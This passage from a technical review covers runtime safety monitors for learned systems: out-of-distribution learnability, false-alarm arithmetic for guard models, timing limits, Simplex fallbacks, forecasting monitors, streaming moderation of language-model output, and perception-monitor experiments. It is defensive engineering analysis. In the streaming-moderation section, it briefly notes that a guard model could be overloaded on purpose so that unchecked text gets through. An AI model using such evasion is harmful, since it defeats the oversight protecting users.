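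With this method, a single calibration can cover many conditions. In the experiments, one monitor estimates 70 basic margins. They cover seven quantities, such as clearance, over five lengths of time, with an "always" and an "at some point" version of each. An operator can join them with "and", which takes the smaller of two margins, or "or", which takes the larger. Neither operation increases the largest error, so if none of the 70 corrected estimates is too high, no combination of them is either. The operator can therefore change the rule without retraining the network or collecting new data, as long as the new rule combines the same basic margins.

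### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

The guarantee no longer holds if the car drives somewhere unlike the places in the calibration episodes. A separate monitor could flag unfamiliar images, but engineers would usually have to train it only on familiar ones, because nobody can collect examples of everything a car might meet. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) investigates when this kind of training can work.

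In this definition, familiar inputs come from one probability distribution and unfamiliar inputs from another. A training method receives n familiar examples and produces a classifier, which must then handle a mixture of both kinds in unknown proportions. Out-of-distribution detection is learnable if, as n grows, the classifier's expected error approaches the lowest error that any available classifier could achieve. The same method must do this at a common rate for every pair of distributions under consideration.

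If every possible pair of distributions is considered, no method succeeds, except in the trivial case where all the available classifiers flag the same inputs. This is because the two distributions may overlap. For example, blurred images of a wet road might occur both in ordinary driving and in the conditions that the monitor should flag. Whether it is better to flag such an image depends on how often it comes from each source, which can't be determined from the familiar examples.

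Detection can be unlearnable even if the two kinds of input never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this under three further assumptions:

- For every input, at least one available classifier would flag it.
- There is no upper limit on the number of different inputs that a classifier may accept.
- The classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can divide into two groups in every possible way.

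The last assumption is surprising because neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which normally makes learning possible when the training data contain examples of every class. For the standard networks and scoring methods that the researchers analyse, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, as long as the network is large enough.

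Digital images technically meet this requirement, because the number of possible images is finite. But for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, that number has more than 29,000 digits. No manufacturer could collect enough examples to benefit from a result that relies on it being finite.

Choosing a better threshold would not help either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

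A monitor can more easily learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if there is a gap between them and familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, analyse a cautious method that accepts an input only if the training examples rule out its being unfamiliar. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the monitor can safely accept anything within τ of a training example. With enough examples, the accepted region includes nearly all familiar inputs. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the same number of examples is enough for every distribution. Otherwise, the number needed depends on the distribution.

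Garov and Chaudhuri also show that a smoothness condition can replace the gap. The condition is that the probability density of either kind of input does not change too abruptly. Without a gap or another such condition, detection remains unlearnable even if the number of examples may differ from one distribution to another. This result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

Whether such a gap exists depends on what the monitor has to recognise. If all the training images show summer roads, a road under deep snow may be far from all of them, while a person in a wheelchair may look much more like the people on foot in those images. Fang and colleagues warn that detection may not be learnable in such near cases and leave open when it is feasible. Whether there is a gap also depends on how the monitor measures distance. Two images may differ greatly in their pixels but hardly at all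 in a network's activations, and the theorems do not identify which measurement would produce a gap. Garov and Chaudhuri think existing methods may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have favourable properties.

Only experiments can show how many of the detector's errors occur on familiar images, where such a monitor would miss them.

### When harm is rare

Theorists have also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that there are limits to what a filter can catch if it uses much less computation than the language model it protects. Even a monitor without such limits has trouble when harm is rare. Most of the guard model's flags were already wrong when one message in 1,000 was harmful, and harm may be much rarer than that.

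Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a better guard model catches 99 per cent of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Among 10 million exchanges, 100 are harmful, and the model catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, so about 1 per cent of its alarms are real.

In general, if a share h of exchanges is harmful, the monitor catches a share c of them and its false alarm rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is

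hc / (hc + (1 − h)f).

Catching more of the harmful exchanges hardly changes the result. A guard model that caught all 100 would still produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false alarm rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000, roughly the rate at which harmful exchanges occur.

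Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. If the assistant declines to answer, it inconveniences users in one harmless exchange in 1,000. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, it takes about 840 hours to find the 99 harmful exchanges among 10,099 alarms. If each alarm concerns a different user and the operator suspends every account involved, it punishes about 100 innocent users for each guilty one.

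A cascade, in which a second monitor that uses more compute rechecks the alarms, can improve these figures. Suppose that the second monitor rechecks the 10,099 alarms, confirms 99 per cent of the real ones and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false ones. About 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. This calculation assumes that the second monitor's false alarm rate is still 1 per cent on exchanges that the guard model wrongly flagged. The two monitors may well make the same mistakes, such as flagging a chemistry student's harmless question, in which case many more false alarms would remain.

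Confirming that a monitor is this accurate also takes a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its false alarm rate is below one in 100,000, an operator would have to run it on about 300,000 exchanges known to be harmless and see no false alarms. Harmful examples are harder to obtain, since 10 million ordinary exchanges would contain only about 100. Someone would also have to find those without relying on the monitor being tested.

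## How much time a check has

A monitor can test exactly the right condition and still fail because its verdict comes too late. For a blocking check, engineers can write the requirement as an inequality, counting from the moment the hazard arises:

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time until the deadline.

Detection time includes waiting for the next image and computing the signal. Decision time may include waiting for further images that agree. Response time lasts until the brakes grip, and the deadline is the last moment when full braking could still prevent the harm.

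A car that travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 25² / (2 × 5) = 62.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view 80 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 17.5 metres, which it covers in 0.7 seconds. A check that takes 50 milliseconds uses 1.25 of those metres. At 30 images a second, waiting until three images show the pedestrian can take up to a tenth of a second from when the pedestrian appears, which uses up to 2.5 metres.

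Once the spare distance is used up, any further delay means the car hits the pedestrian. If it starts braking 1.25 metres too late, it hits them at 3.5 metres per second. If it starts 2.5 metres too late, the speed is 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h.

Handing control to a driver takes far longer. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, follows earlier research in putting a person's reaction time at three seconds or more in a vehicle travelling at 30 miles an hour. The car in the example would cover 75 metres in three seconds, more than four times the distance it has to spare.

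Robot makers use the same calculation to work out how far a robot must stay from people. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, describes the method in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people. The distance must allow for the robot's reaction time and stopping time, the movement of both the robot and the person, and measurement error. If a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second, every extra 100 milliseconds of checking adds 26 centimetres to that distance.

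### Average and worst-case times

The inequality has to hold when somebody steps into the road, and an average can hide a delay at that moment. For example, a check might usually take 10 milliseconds but take 200 milliseconds for one image in 10,000. At 30 images a second, the long delay occurs about every five and a half minutes, and the car travels 5 metres while it lasts. Random delays would seldom coincide with a hazard, but a monitor that examines each detected object separately takes longest in a crowded street, where a pedestrian is also most likely to step out.

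Engineers look for the worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on particular hardware for any input. Measurements show only the longest time observed so far. To get a true upper limit, engineers have to analyse the longest route through the program and the slowest behaviour of the processor, and the result may be far above any time they observe. Many neural networks for images make part of this analysis easier because they carry out the same operations on every image, so most of the variation in time comes from the hardware and from other programs. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict can produce text of any length, so its operator has to cap the number of tokens.

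Certification work has paid limited attention to whether response times are predictable. Delseny and colleagues mention the concern but set it aside as a matter of implementation. Gao and colleagues recommend that researchers report response-time percentiles and the share of checks that miss their deadline while the system is under load, with failed attempts included.

Rare delays, like rare false alarms, take a lot of testing to rule out. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one check in a million is late, an engineer needs about three million checks without a late one, which takes about 28 hours at 30 images a second. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but successive images of the same road are far from independent, so 28 hours on an empty motorway would not reveal a delay that occurs only in crowds.

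### Monitors that share a computer

A monitor can also delay the function it guards. A detector that needs 25 milliseconds per image can keep up with images that arrive every 33 milliseconds. If a monitor that needs 10 milliseconds runs on the same processor, the two together need 35 milliseconds and fall behind by almost 2 milliseconds with every image. After two seconds, the detector is working on an image about a tenth of a second old. The engineers then have to skip images or run the monitor less often. F, the developer of automated driving whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed, described this problem.

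Moving the monitor to another core of the same processor does not always help, because the cores usually fetch data from the same memory and have to wait for each other. Gao and colleagues warn that these delays may not show up in bench tests of a single component. They also point out that a fault in shared scheduling, memory or power can disable a robot's learned model and its safeguards at the same time.

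Separate hardware removes most of the competition, but it adds cost, weight and power consumption, and copying each image to the second computer takes time. If both computers share a power supply, a fault in it can still stop both.

Reserved time slots are an alternative that needs no second computer. In a 10-millisecond cycle, for example, the controller might get 6 milliseconds and the monitor 3, with 1 left for switching between them. Neither program can then take the other's time. But engineers have to size the monitor's slot for its worst case, so if the monitor normally finishes in 1 millisecond, a fifth of the processor's time is usually wasted. The monitor also can't detect a hazard that arises just after its slot until the next cycle. Engineers can divide access to memory in a similar way. Gao and colleagues cite MemGuard, a system that reserves a share of the memory bandwidth.

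No arrangement prevents every delay, so a system also needs a rule for late results. In the design that Gao and colleagues describe, each batch of actions from a robot's learned model has an expiry time. The model may produce batches slowly, while a faster layer checks them and blocks any that have expired unless it can approve them again. Sensor readings carry timestamps for the same reason, because a correct calculation from an old reading can send a gripper to where a cup used to be. Comparing timestamps takes very little computation, but it doesn't detect actions that are on time and wrong, such as picking up the wrong cup.

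### Switching while the fallback can still recover

The fallback also needs time to work. In a Simplex architecture, an unverified advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, and a switch transfers control to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. Aerospace engineers often call this arrangement runtime assurance.

Designers of such a system first work out its recoverable region, which contains every state from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at rate a, the region consists of all distances greater than v²/2a. The switch cannot wait until the car reaches the edge of this region, because the car keeps moving between checks, while the monitor computes and while control changes hands. If these delays add up to τ seconds and the car holds its speed, the switch has to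 fire at a distance of at least

vτ + v²/2a.

A slower check therefore means the system must switch earlier. The table applies the formula to a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its last column shows how fast the car may drive if it can detect obstacles only up to 80 metres ahead.

| Total delay | Distance at which the switch must fire at 90 km/h | Highest speed at which the car can stop within 80 m |
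|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 65 m | 100 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 75 m | 93 km/h |
| 1 s | 87.5 m | 85 km/h |
| 3 s | 137.5 m | 61 km/h |

With a delay of three seconds, the fallback has to take control 137.5 metres from an obstacle, although the car could stop in less than half that distance. In most such cases the neural network would probably have braked in time by itself, so the slow check causes many needless interventions. Prebet and colleagues' monitor for motorway driving allows for the delay in the same way, by assuming that the car will not react again for T seconds.

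The formula is simple because only speed and distance matter. When a machine's state takes more quantities to describe, finding the recoverable region can take too long. According to Gao and colleagues, the standard method computes a value at every point of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of quantities. With 100 values for each quantity, two quantities require 10,000 points and six require a trillion. Approximations are faster but may weaken the guarantee.

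Engineers can do much of the computation for a check before the machine starts. Gao and colleagues describe a study by Bak and colleagues in which a motor of limited strength balances a pendulum upright. The study combined a recoverable region computed in advance with a calculation, during operation, of the states the pendulum could reach. This made it possible to verify the switching between controllers, but only for that model of the pendulum.

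Another approach, the predictive safety filter, checks each command the learned controller proposes. It approves the command only if it can find a path that the machine could follow afterwards, staying within all its limits and ending in a safe state. This allows more freedom than a fixed distance, but the search has to finish within the control cycle. If the search fails, the machine can still follow the rest of the last path found, provided that the model of its motion is accurate. Gao and colleagues caution that the guarantees depend on the computation finishing on time and do not cover every failure of the search.

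A Simplex system also needs a rule for returning control to the neural network. If the network regained control as soon as the car was just inside the safe distance, the switch might fire again at the next check, and the car would brake and accelerate in quick succession. Requiring a wider margin for the return than for the takeover prevents this, but the slower controller then drives the car for longer.

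The response time also depends on the kind of stop. Gao and colleagues list three categories from the machinery standard IEC 60204-1: cutting the power at once, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping under control with the power still on. Cutting the power at once saves the time needed to plan and carry out a controlled stop, but an arm without power may drop its load. Engineers therefore have to time the response that is safe for the particular machine, which may not be the fastest one.

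### Forecasting a violation

A monitor can gain time by predicting a violation before it happens. Sharifi trained such monitors for a simulated aircraft that taxies along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a controller steers using those estimates. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line and within 5 degrees of its direction. Sharifi also tested the method on a simulated car that keeps to its lane.

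The monitor receives the network's recent estimates, the aircraft's recent deviations, and conditions such as the time of day and cloud cover, but not the network's activations. It uses these to forecast a range of likely deviations for each of the next three seconds. The operator chooses how cautious the monitor should be. At the median setting, it raises an alarm if the median of the forecast range crosses the limit. At the cautious setting, it raises an alarm if the 99.5th percentile crosses the limit. The real deviation should exceed that percentile in only one of every 200 forecasts.

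The most accurate of the four forecasting models in these tests was the temporal fusion transformer, a type of neural network for data that change over time. It produced these results:

| Limit | Violations predicted, median setting | Correct alarms, median setting | Violations predicted, cautious setting | Correct alarms, cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, distance from the line | 98.5% | 99.3% | almost 100% | 92.4% |
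| Aircraft, heading | 61.8% | 80.4% | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car, position in its lane | 62.7% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

At the cautious setting, more than nine in ten alarms about the aircraft's distance were correct, compared with fewer than a third of those about its heading. The number of false alarms was similar, about 4,000 for distance and 4,800 for heading. The shares differ because the aircraft broke the distance limit far more often. Sharifi's figures imply that it broke the distance limit in about 49,000 test cases and the heading limit in only about 2,300. On a real runway, both kinds of violation would be rare, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct.

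The large number of violations also makes the first row look better than it is. Sharifi ran 1,996 simulations, so the 49,000 cases average about 25 per simulation. In many of them, the aircraft must already have been too far from the line when the monitor made its forecast, and recognising an existing violation is much easier than predicting a new one. The percentages also count a warning one second ahead the same as a warning three seconds ahead. Even three seconds would only just cover a person's reaction time, leaving no time to steer back.

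A real aircraft would also have to measure its actual deviation without using the neural network, for example by satellite navigation. The simulator provided the exact value.

Three of the four models took about 2 milliseconds on average, whether they forecast 3 seconds or 12, because they compute the whole forecast at once. The fourth, DeepAR, forecasts one second at a time, so it takes longer to make longer forecasts. It took 10 milliseconds to forecast 12 seconds from 36 seconds of past data, and well over 10 milliseconds when it used 108 seconds of past data. DeepAR was the most accurate model for 12-second forecasts, but the best 3-second forecasts were more accurate. An operator who wants a longer warning therefore has to accept more errors, a slower check or both.

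*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), the paper version of this research, compares these times with timings from real machines. A competition for driverless racing cars allows planning and control modules at most 10 milliseconds per cycle, and the vision systems of several small aircraft take 12 to 16 milliseconds. The monitor's average of 2 milliseconds is encouragingly below the 10-millisecond maximum, but the comparison leaves out the monitor's slowest runs. For the aircraft, the monitor's data also have a resolution of one second, so a deviation that begins just after one reading does not appear until the next. The 2-millisecond computation adds very little to that delay.

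Similar monitors exist for robots that handle objects or move around a building. Gao and colleagues describe one that uses a learned model to simulate the outcomes of a robot's next actions and flags the actions likely to end in failure. It can warn earlier than a monitor that waits until a problem is visible, if the simulation is accurate and finishes in time.

Sentinel, another system in their survey, uses different detectors for urgent and less urgent failures. A quick statistical test compares the actions that the robot's model planned a moment ago with those it plans now, since large disagreements indicate erratic behaviour. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, checks whether the robot is moving steadily but making no progress with its task. This check takes much more computation, so Sentinel uses it only for less urgent failures. In tests on simulated and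 real robots, the two detectors together found 18 per cent more failures than either did alone.

That figure does not include how early the alarms came. Gao and colleagues define lead time as the interval between an alarm and the failure, and they want researchers to report it alongside misses and false alarms. Lead time is hard to measure because a successful intervention prevents the failure. Researchers have to let the robot fail, which is more expensive with real equipment than in a simulator.

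### Checking text while a model writes it

Unlike a car, a chat assistant can wait for a check to finish. If the operator holds back the text until then, a slow check does no harm beyond trying the user's patience. The time available for the check therefore depends on how long users will wait for a response.

Suppose a language model writes 50 tokens a second and a guard model takes a tenth of a second for each check. If the guard model checks only the user's message, the answer starts a tenth of a second late, or sooner if the two models run in parallel, but the check cannot catch a harmful answer to a message that looked harmless. If the guard model checks the full answer before the user sees any of it, it has all the context, but the user waits just over ten seconds for the first word of a 500-token answer. An operator can avoid this wait by showing the text as the model writes it, but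 then the check finishes only after the user has seen the answer.

Streaming moderation lies between these two. The system holds back a batch of tokens, checks it and releases it while the language model writes the next one. Holding back 32 tokens delays the first visible word by 0.64 seconds, plus a tenth of a second for the check. After that, the user notices no further delay as long as each check is shorter than the 0.64 seconds the model takes to write another batch. Checking every batch requires more computation than checking once at the end.

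A larger batch gives the guard model more text to judge. Checking after every token gives the shortest delay, but the newest text may break off mid-phrase. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that checking such fragments leads to frequent guard model calls and unstable decisions. It presents a guard model that checks each sentence as soon as the language model completes it. A buffer holds the sentence back until the guard model approves it, while the language model continues to write. To train the guard model to recognise harm early, the researchers built a collection of texts with a label for every sentence, covering eight categories of harm.

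The delay varies with sentence length. At 50 tokens a second, a 20-token sentence takes 0.4 seconds to write and an 80-token sentence takes 1.6. Program code may contain no sentence endings, so an operator would need to set an upper limit on the batch. Sentence-by-sentence checking also doesn't remove the basic weakness of streaming. If a set of instructions becomes recognisably dangerous only at the sixth sentence, the user already has the first five.

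How fast a guard model must be depends on the speed of the language model it checks. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which proposes forecasting the safety of an answer while the model is still writing it, divides the time the guard model needs for a decision by the average time the language model needs for a token. A guard model that makes one decision per token keeps up if this ratio is below 1. The tests compared guard models with the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100 processors.

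At 50 tokens a second, the language model takes 20 milliseconds per token. A guard model that decides in 10 milliseconds has a ratio of 0.5 and causes little delay. One that needs 30 milliseconds has a ratio of 1.5, and no buffer can make up for that over a long answer. *Predict, Don't React* explains that the buffer mainly affects when the first words appear, after which the text reaches the user at roughly the guard model's pace. With the 30-millisecond guard model, that pace would be about 33 tokens a second instead of 50, and a 500-token answer would take 15 seconds instead of 10. The same guard model might keep up with a larger language model that writes more slowly. It would also keep up if it checked tokens in batches of 32, because it would have 640 milliseconds for each decision.

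The researchers concluded from these measurements that streaming moderation is practical. The measurements apply once the model has started its answer and is writing steadily. A busy service may be slower because requests from many users queue for the same processors, so an operator would also need to know the delays at peak times.

Even then, some verdicts will come late, and the operator has to decide what the system does while it waits. If it holds the text back, the answer stalls partway through. If it releases the text after, say, one second, users get unchecked text whenever the guard model is overloaded, and someone could try to overload it deliberately to evade the check.

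## Whether stand-in conditions predict errors: experiments on perception

Even a check that finishes on time prevents little harm if its condition rarely holds when the model is wrong. Researchers test this by running a perception model and its monitor on labelled images and counting how many of the model's errors the monitor flags. Many studies have instead measured how well a monitor recognises unfamiliar images, which can make the same monitor look much better or worse.

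### Five stand-in conditions

Most of these experiments use image classifiers, which assign each image a class, such as "cat" or "lorry", from a fixed list. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the main monitors that researchers proposed for these classifiers between 2017 and 2021.

The simplest condition is low softmax confidence. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the values add up to 1. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and lorry become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The monitor flags the image if the largest value, here 0.84, is below a threshold. This check takes almost no extra computation. However, softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 14, 12 and 11 would give the same confidence.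 A variant called the energy score uses the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by, which is about 4.2 for the first set of logits and 14.2 for the second.

Another condition is distance from the training data. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the activations of a late layer. For each class, they compute the average activations and how much these vary. If one activation averages 5 for cats with a standard deviation of 1, an image with a value of 8 is three standard deviations from the cat average. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many activations and accounts for how they vary together.

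In 2019, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed storing the activation patterns of the training images and rejecting any image whose pattern is new. A pattern can record just whether each neuron is active. Forty neurons then have about a trillion possible patterns, and 50,000 training images can produce at most 50,000 of them. Unless engineers track only a small number of neurons or accept patterns that differ slightly from the stored ones, the monitor will flag nearly every image.

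Box monitors, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling introduced in 2020, record ranges instead of patterns. For each class, the monitor stores the lowest and highest value of every activation among the training images. These ranges form a box with one dimension per activation, and the monitor flags an image if any of its values lies outside the box. For a layer with 512 activations and ten classes, the boxes contain 10,240 numbers, or about 40 kilobytes at four bytes each. Checking an image against one box takes at most 1,024 comparisons. The Mahalanobis distance needs a table of how each pair of activations varies together. For the same layer, that table has 262,144 entries and takes up about a megabyte.

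Engineers can also write rules by hand, which Kang and colleagues called model assertions in 2018. Some of their rules restrict the shape of the boxes that a detector draws around objects, and others compare successive images. If the detector finds a car in the first and third images but not in the second, it probably missed the car in the second. This check needs no access to activations, but it cannot flag the miss until the third image arrives. It also can't catch an error that persists. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, its results show no inconsistency between images.

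### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Suppose a classifier mislabels 90 of 900 ordinary test images and 30 of 100 foggy ones. One monitor detects fog perfectly. Another flags the images that the classifier labels with low confidence, which are 95 ordinary images (60 mislabelled) and 30 foggy ones (25 mislabelled).

| | Fog monitor | Confidence monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy images flagged | 100 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
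| Ordinary images flagged | 0 of 900 | 95 of 900 |
| Errors caught | 30 of 120 | 85 of 120 |
| Correct answers rejected | 70 of 880 | 40 of 880 |

The fog monitor would score perfectly on a test of recognising unfamiliar images, even though it misses three-quarters of the errors. The confidence monitor would do badly on that test, but it catches more errors and rejects fewer correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues looked for the same effect in standard image collections. They used CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They combined each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the original images, and three contained images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. They tested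 two types of neural network on each combination, giving 54 scenarios.

The researchers first simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using their knowledge of where each image came from. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in at least half of the scenarios, because the networks also misclassified ordinary images. It did worse with altered versions of ordinary images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

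One network classified 93.7 per cent of the ordinary CIFAR10 test images correctly, and 80.4 per cent after the researchers doubled the brightness. In a test with equal numbers of ordinary and brightened images, a monitor that flagged exactly the brightened ones would catch 76 per cent of the errors, but four in five of its alarms would be for images the network had classified correctly. The equal split also makes the monitor look better than it would be in use. If only one image in 100 were brightened, it would catch 3 per cent of the errors.

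Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: softmax confidence, the energy score, a version of each that limits unusually high activations, the Mahalanobis distance and boxes. The ranking depended on the measure, as the box monitor caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. For the five monitors that need a threshold, the researchers chose the threshold that best balanced cases caught against false alarms. Finding that threshold requires labels, which engineers do not have for conditions they have not yet encountered. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong answers and accept correct ones.

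The experiments also led to a small improvement in box monitors. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and such images often have unusual activations that enlarge the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68 per cent. Guérin and colleagues did not measure how much time or memory the monitors used.

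In the paper that introduced safety gain, Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on ordinary and brightened CIFAR10 images. One monitor used the classifier's own activations, and the other used those of an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The autoencoder monitor was much better at recognising brightened images, but it was only somewhat more likely to flag wrong answers than correct ones. When the results are converted into rates, it flagged 57 per cent of the wrong answers and 45 per cent of the correct ones. The monitor that used the classifier's activations flagged 23 per cent of both, so it did no better than flagging images at random.

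### Three monitors for a runway detector

More recent experiments have also produced weak results. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Three of its five authors had worked on the experiments of Guérin and colleagues, so it is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

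The first monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the limits of a normal approach. The second computes four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, and flags the image if any value was rare in training. The third is a box monitor that reads the network's last layer before the output.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The researchers counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there or located it too inaccurately. By this definition, 20.2 per cent of the images were wrong. The researchers give their results as shares of all images, but converting them into shares of the wrong images and of the correct images makes it easier to compare the monitors with chance.

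| Monitor | Wrong images flagged | Correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Boxes | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. The box monitor was clearly better but still missed four in five. Together, the monitors rejected 39 per cent of the correct images, a severe form of the loss that F described to Heyn and colleagues. Dario and colleagues accept that such losses are too high for safety-critical use.

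They also conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, because the combination caught nearly as many errors as the sum of what each caught separately. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that flagged images at random, independently and at the same rates, would together catch about half of the errors, slightly more than the real monitors did.

The researchers then added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness to the images. In the thickest fog, the monitor of image properties caught 96 per cent of the errors but also flagged 94 per cent of the correct images, so it was in effect detecting the fog. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are relatively rare in practice.

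The box monitor did worst under the heaviest noise, where it flagged 6 per cent of the wrong images and 46 per cent of the correct ones. This is probably because it checks only the runways that the network detects. If noise hides the runway completely, the network detects nothing, and the monitor has no activations to check. A box monitor on a car would have the same gap whenever the detector missed a pedestrian.

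Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 images in the original training set met the written operating conditions for a normal approach, and the researchers removed the rest before training the network. They describe box monitors as fast but, like Guérin and colleagues, did not measure the monitors' running time or memory use.

### Learning a monitor from degraded images

The impossibility results of Fang and colleagues concern monitors that learn only from familiar images. Engineers can avoid this restriction for the problems they foresee by producing difficult images themselves. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, present a process for doing this, which they developed mainly at the University of York:

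1. List the conditions likely to impair the model, such as fog or rain on the lens, and write a formula that imitates the effect of each on an image.
2. Apply every combination of effects and strengths to a collection of clear, labelled images, which produces one degraded set for each combination.
3. Run the model on each set and record its accuracy.
4. Give every image in a set the same risk label, according to the model's accuracy on that set.
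5. Train a second neural network to predict the risk label from the image alone, and test it on images kept back from training.

The researchers tried the process on a network that reads speed-limit signs. They used 4,110 small images from a German collection, on which the network was 98 per cent accurate. Their haze formula mixes each pixel with a fixed colour. At a strength of 0.4, a pixel with brightness 100 under haze of brightness 200 becomes 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140. Their blur formula replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

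The researchers combined five strengths of haze with five of blur to make 25 sets of images, 102,750 images in total. They assumed that the car could drive normally if accuracy was at least 70 per cent, must limit its speed if accuracy was between 40 and 70 per cent, and must stop or hand over control if accuracy was below 40 per cent. Fifteen sets fell into the first category, seven into the second and three into the third. The monitor predicted the right category for 92 per cent of the test images.

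That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that always answered "normal" would have been right for 15 of the 25 sets, or 60 per cent of the time. The test images were also very similar to the training images. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before dividing them, so versions of the same photograph with different amounts of haze could appear in both the training and test data. Dario and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images of each runway together when they divided their training data. The York test also used the same 25 combinations of haze and blur as the training, so it does not show how the monitor would handle snow or a cracked lens.

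A more basic limitation is that each label applies to a whole set of images. If the network reads 65 per cent of the signs in a set correctly, every image in that set gets the label for limited speed, including those it reads correctly. The roughly 2 per cent of clear images that the network misreads get the label "normal". The monitor therefore learns to recognise how degraded an image is, which is still a stand-in for whether the network has misread the sign.

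Vardal and colleagues present the experiment as a simple demonstration and say that realistic tests will need more kinds of degradation, applied unevenly across the image. Each added effect multiplies the number of sets, so six effects at five strengths each would require 15,625 sets and, with the same photographs, about 64 million images. The monitor also adds a second neural network that has to process every image while the car is driving, and the researchers give no figures for its computing time or memory.

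### From errors caught to accidents avoided

A monitor that catches an error prevents an accident only if the error would have caused one and the car can still respond. Guerin and colleagues used a simulator to compare the errors a monitor caught with the accidents it prevented. In their scenario, a car is driving along a city street when a pedestrian suddenly steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checks whether the image has enough contrast and whether objects appear more suddenly than is plausible, and any alarm stops the car. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times with faults such as smoke, rain, sun flare and missing parts of the image.

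The monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors, counted image by image, and raised false alarms on only 6.5 per cent of all images. But it prevented only half of the accidents that would have ended about eight of the 53 runs without it. It also reduced the car's availability by 80 per cent, because the car did not start again after an alarm. If false alarms were spread evenly, the first would come about 15 images into a 220-image run.

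Even the count of accidents avoided is optimistic, because the simulated car stopped instantly. A real car braking from 50 km/h at 5 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop.

In another test, a drone had to make an emergency landing away from roads and buildings. A neural network proposed landing spots from a low-resolution image, and the monitor re-examined each spot at full resolution. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when measured by the unsafe spots it rejected, but only about a third when measured by the safety of the place where the drone finally landed. False alarms were dangerous because a drone with no approved spot left would stop its motors and parachute down wherever it was.

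### When the monitored model changes

Companies retrain their models regularly, and a monitor may not work as well with the new version. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this with a neural network that drives a simulated car. The monitor, which contains no learned model, uses a laser scanner to measure the distance and relative speed of obstacles, and it brakes when the car gets too close.

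The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version on 2,400 trips. They first let the car drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Then they replayed the same trip with the monitor, but allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This kept earlier false alarms from changing the course of the trip, so the replay showed whether the monitor could prevent that particular crash. The table gives the results for two of the versions, tested with twice the usual number of vehicles on the road.

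| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
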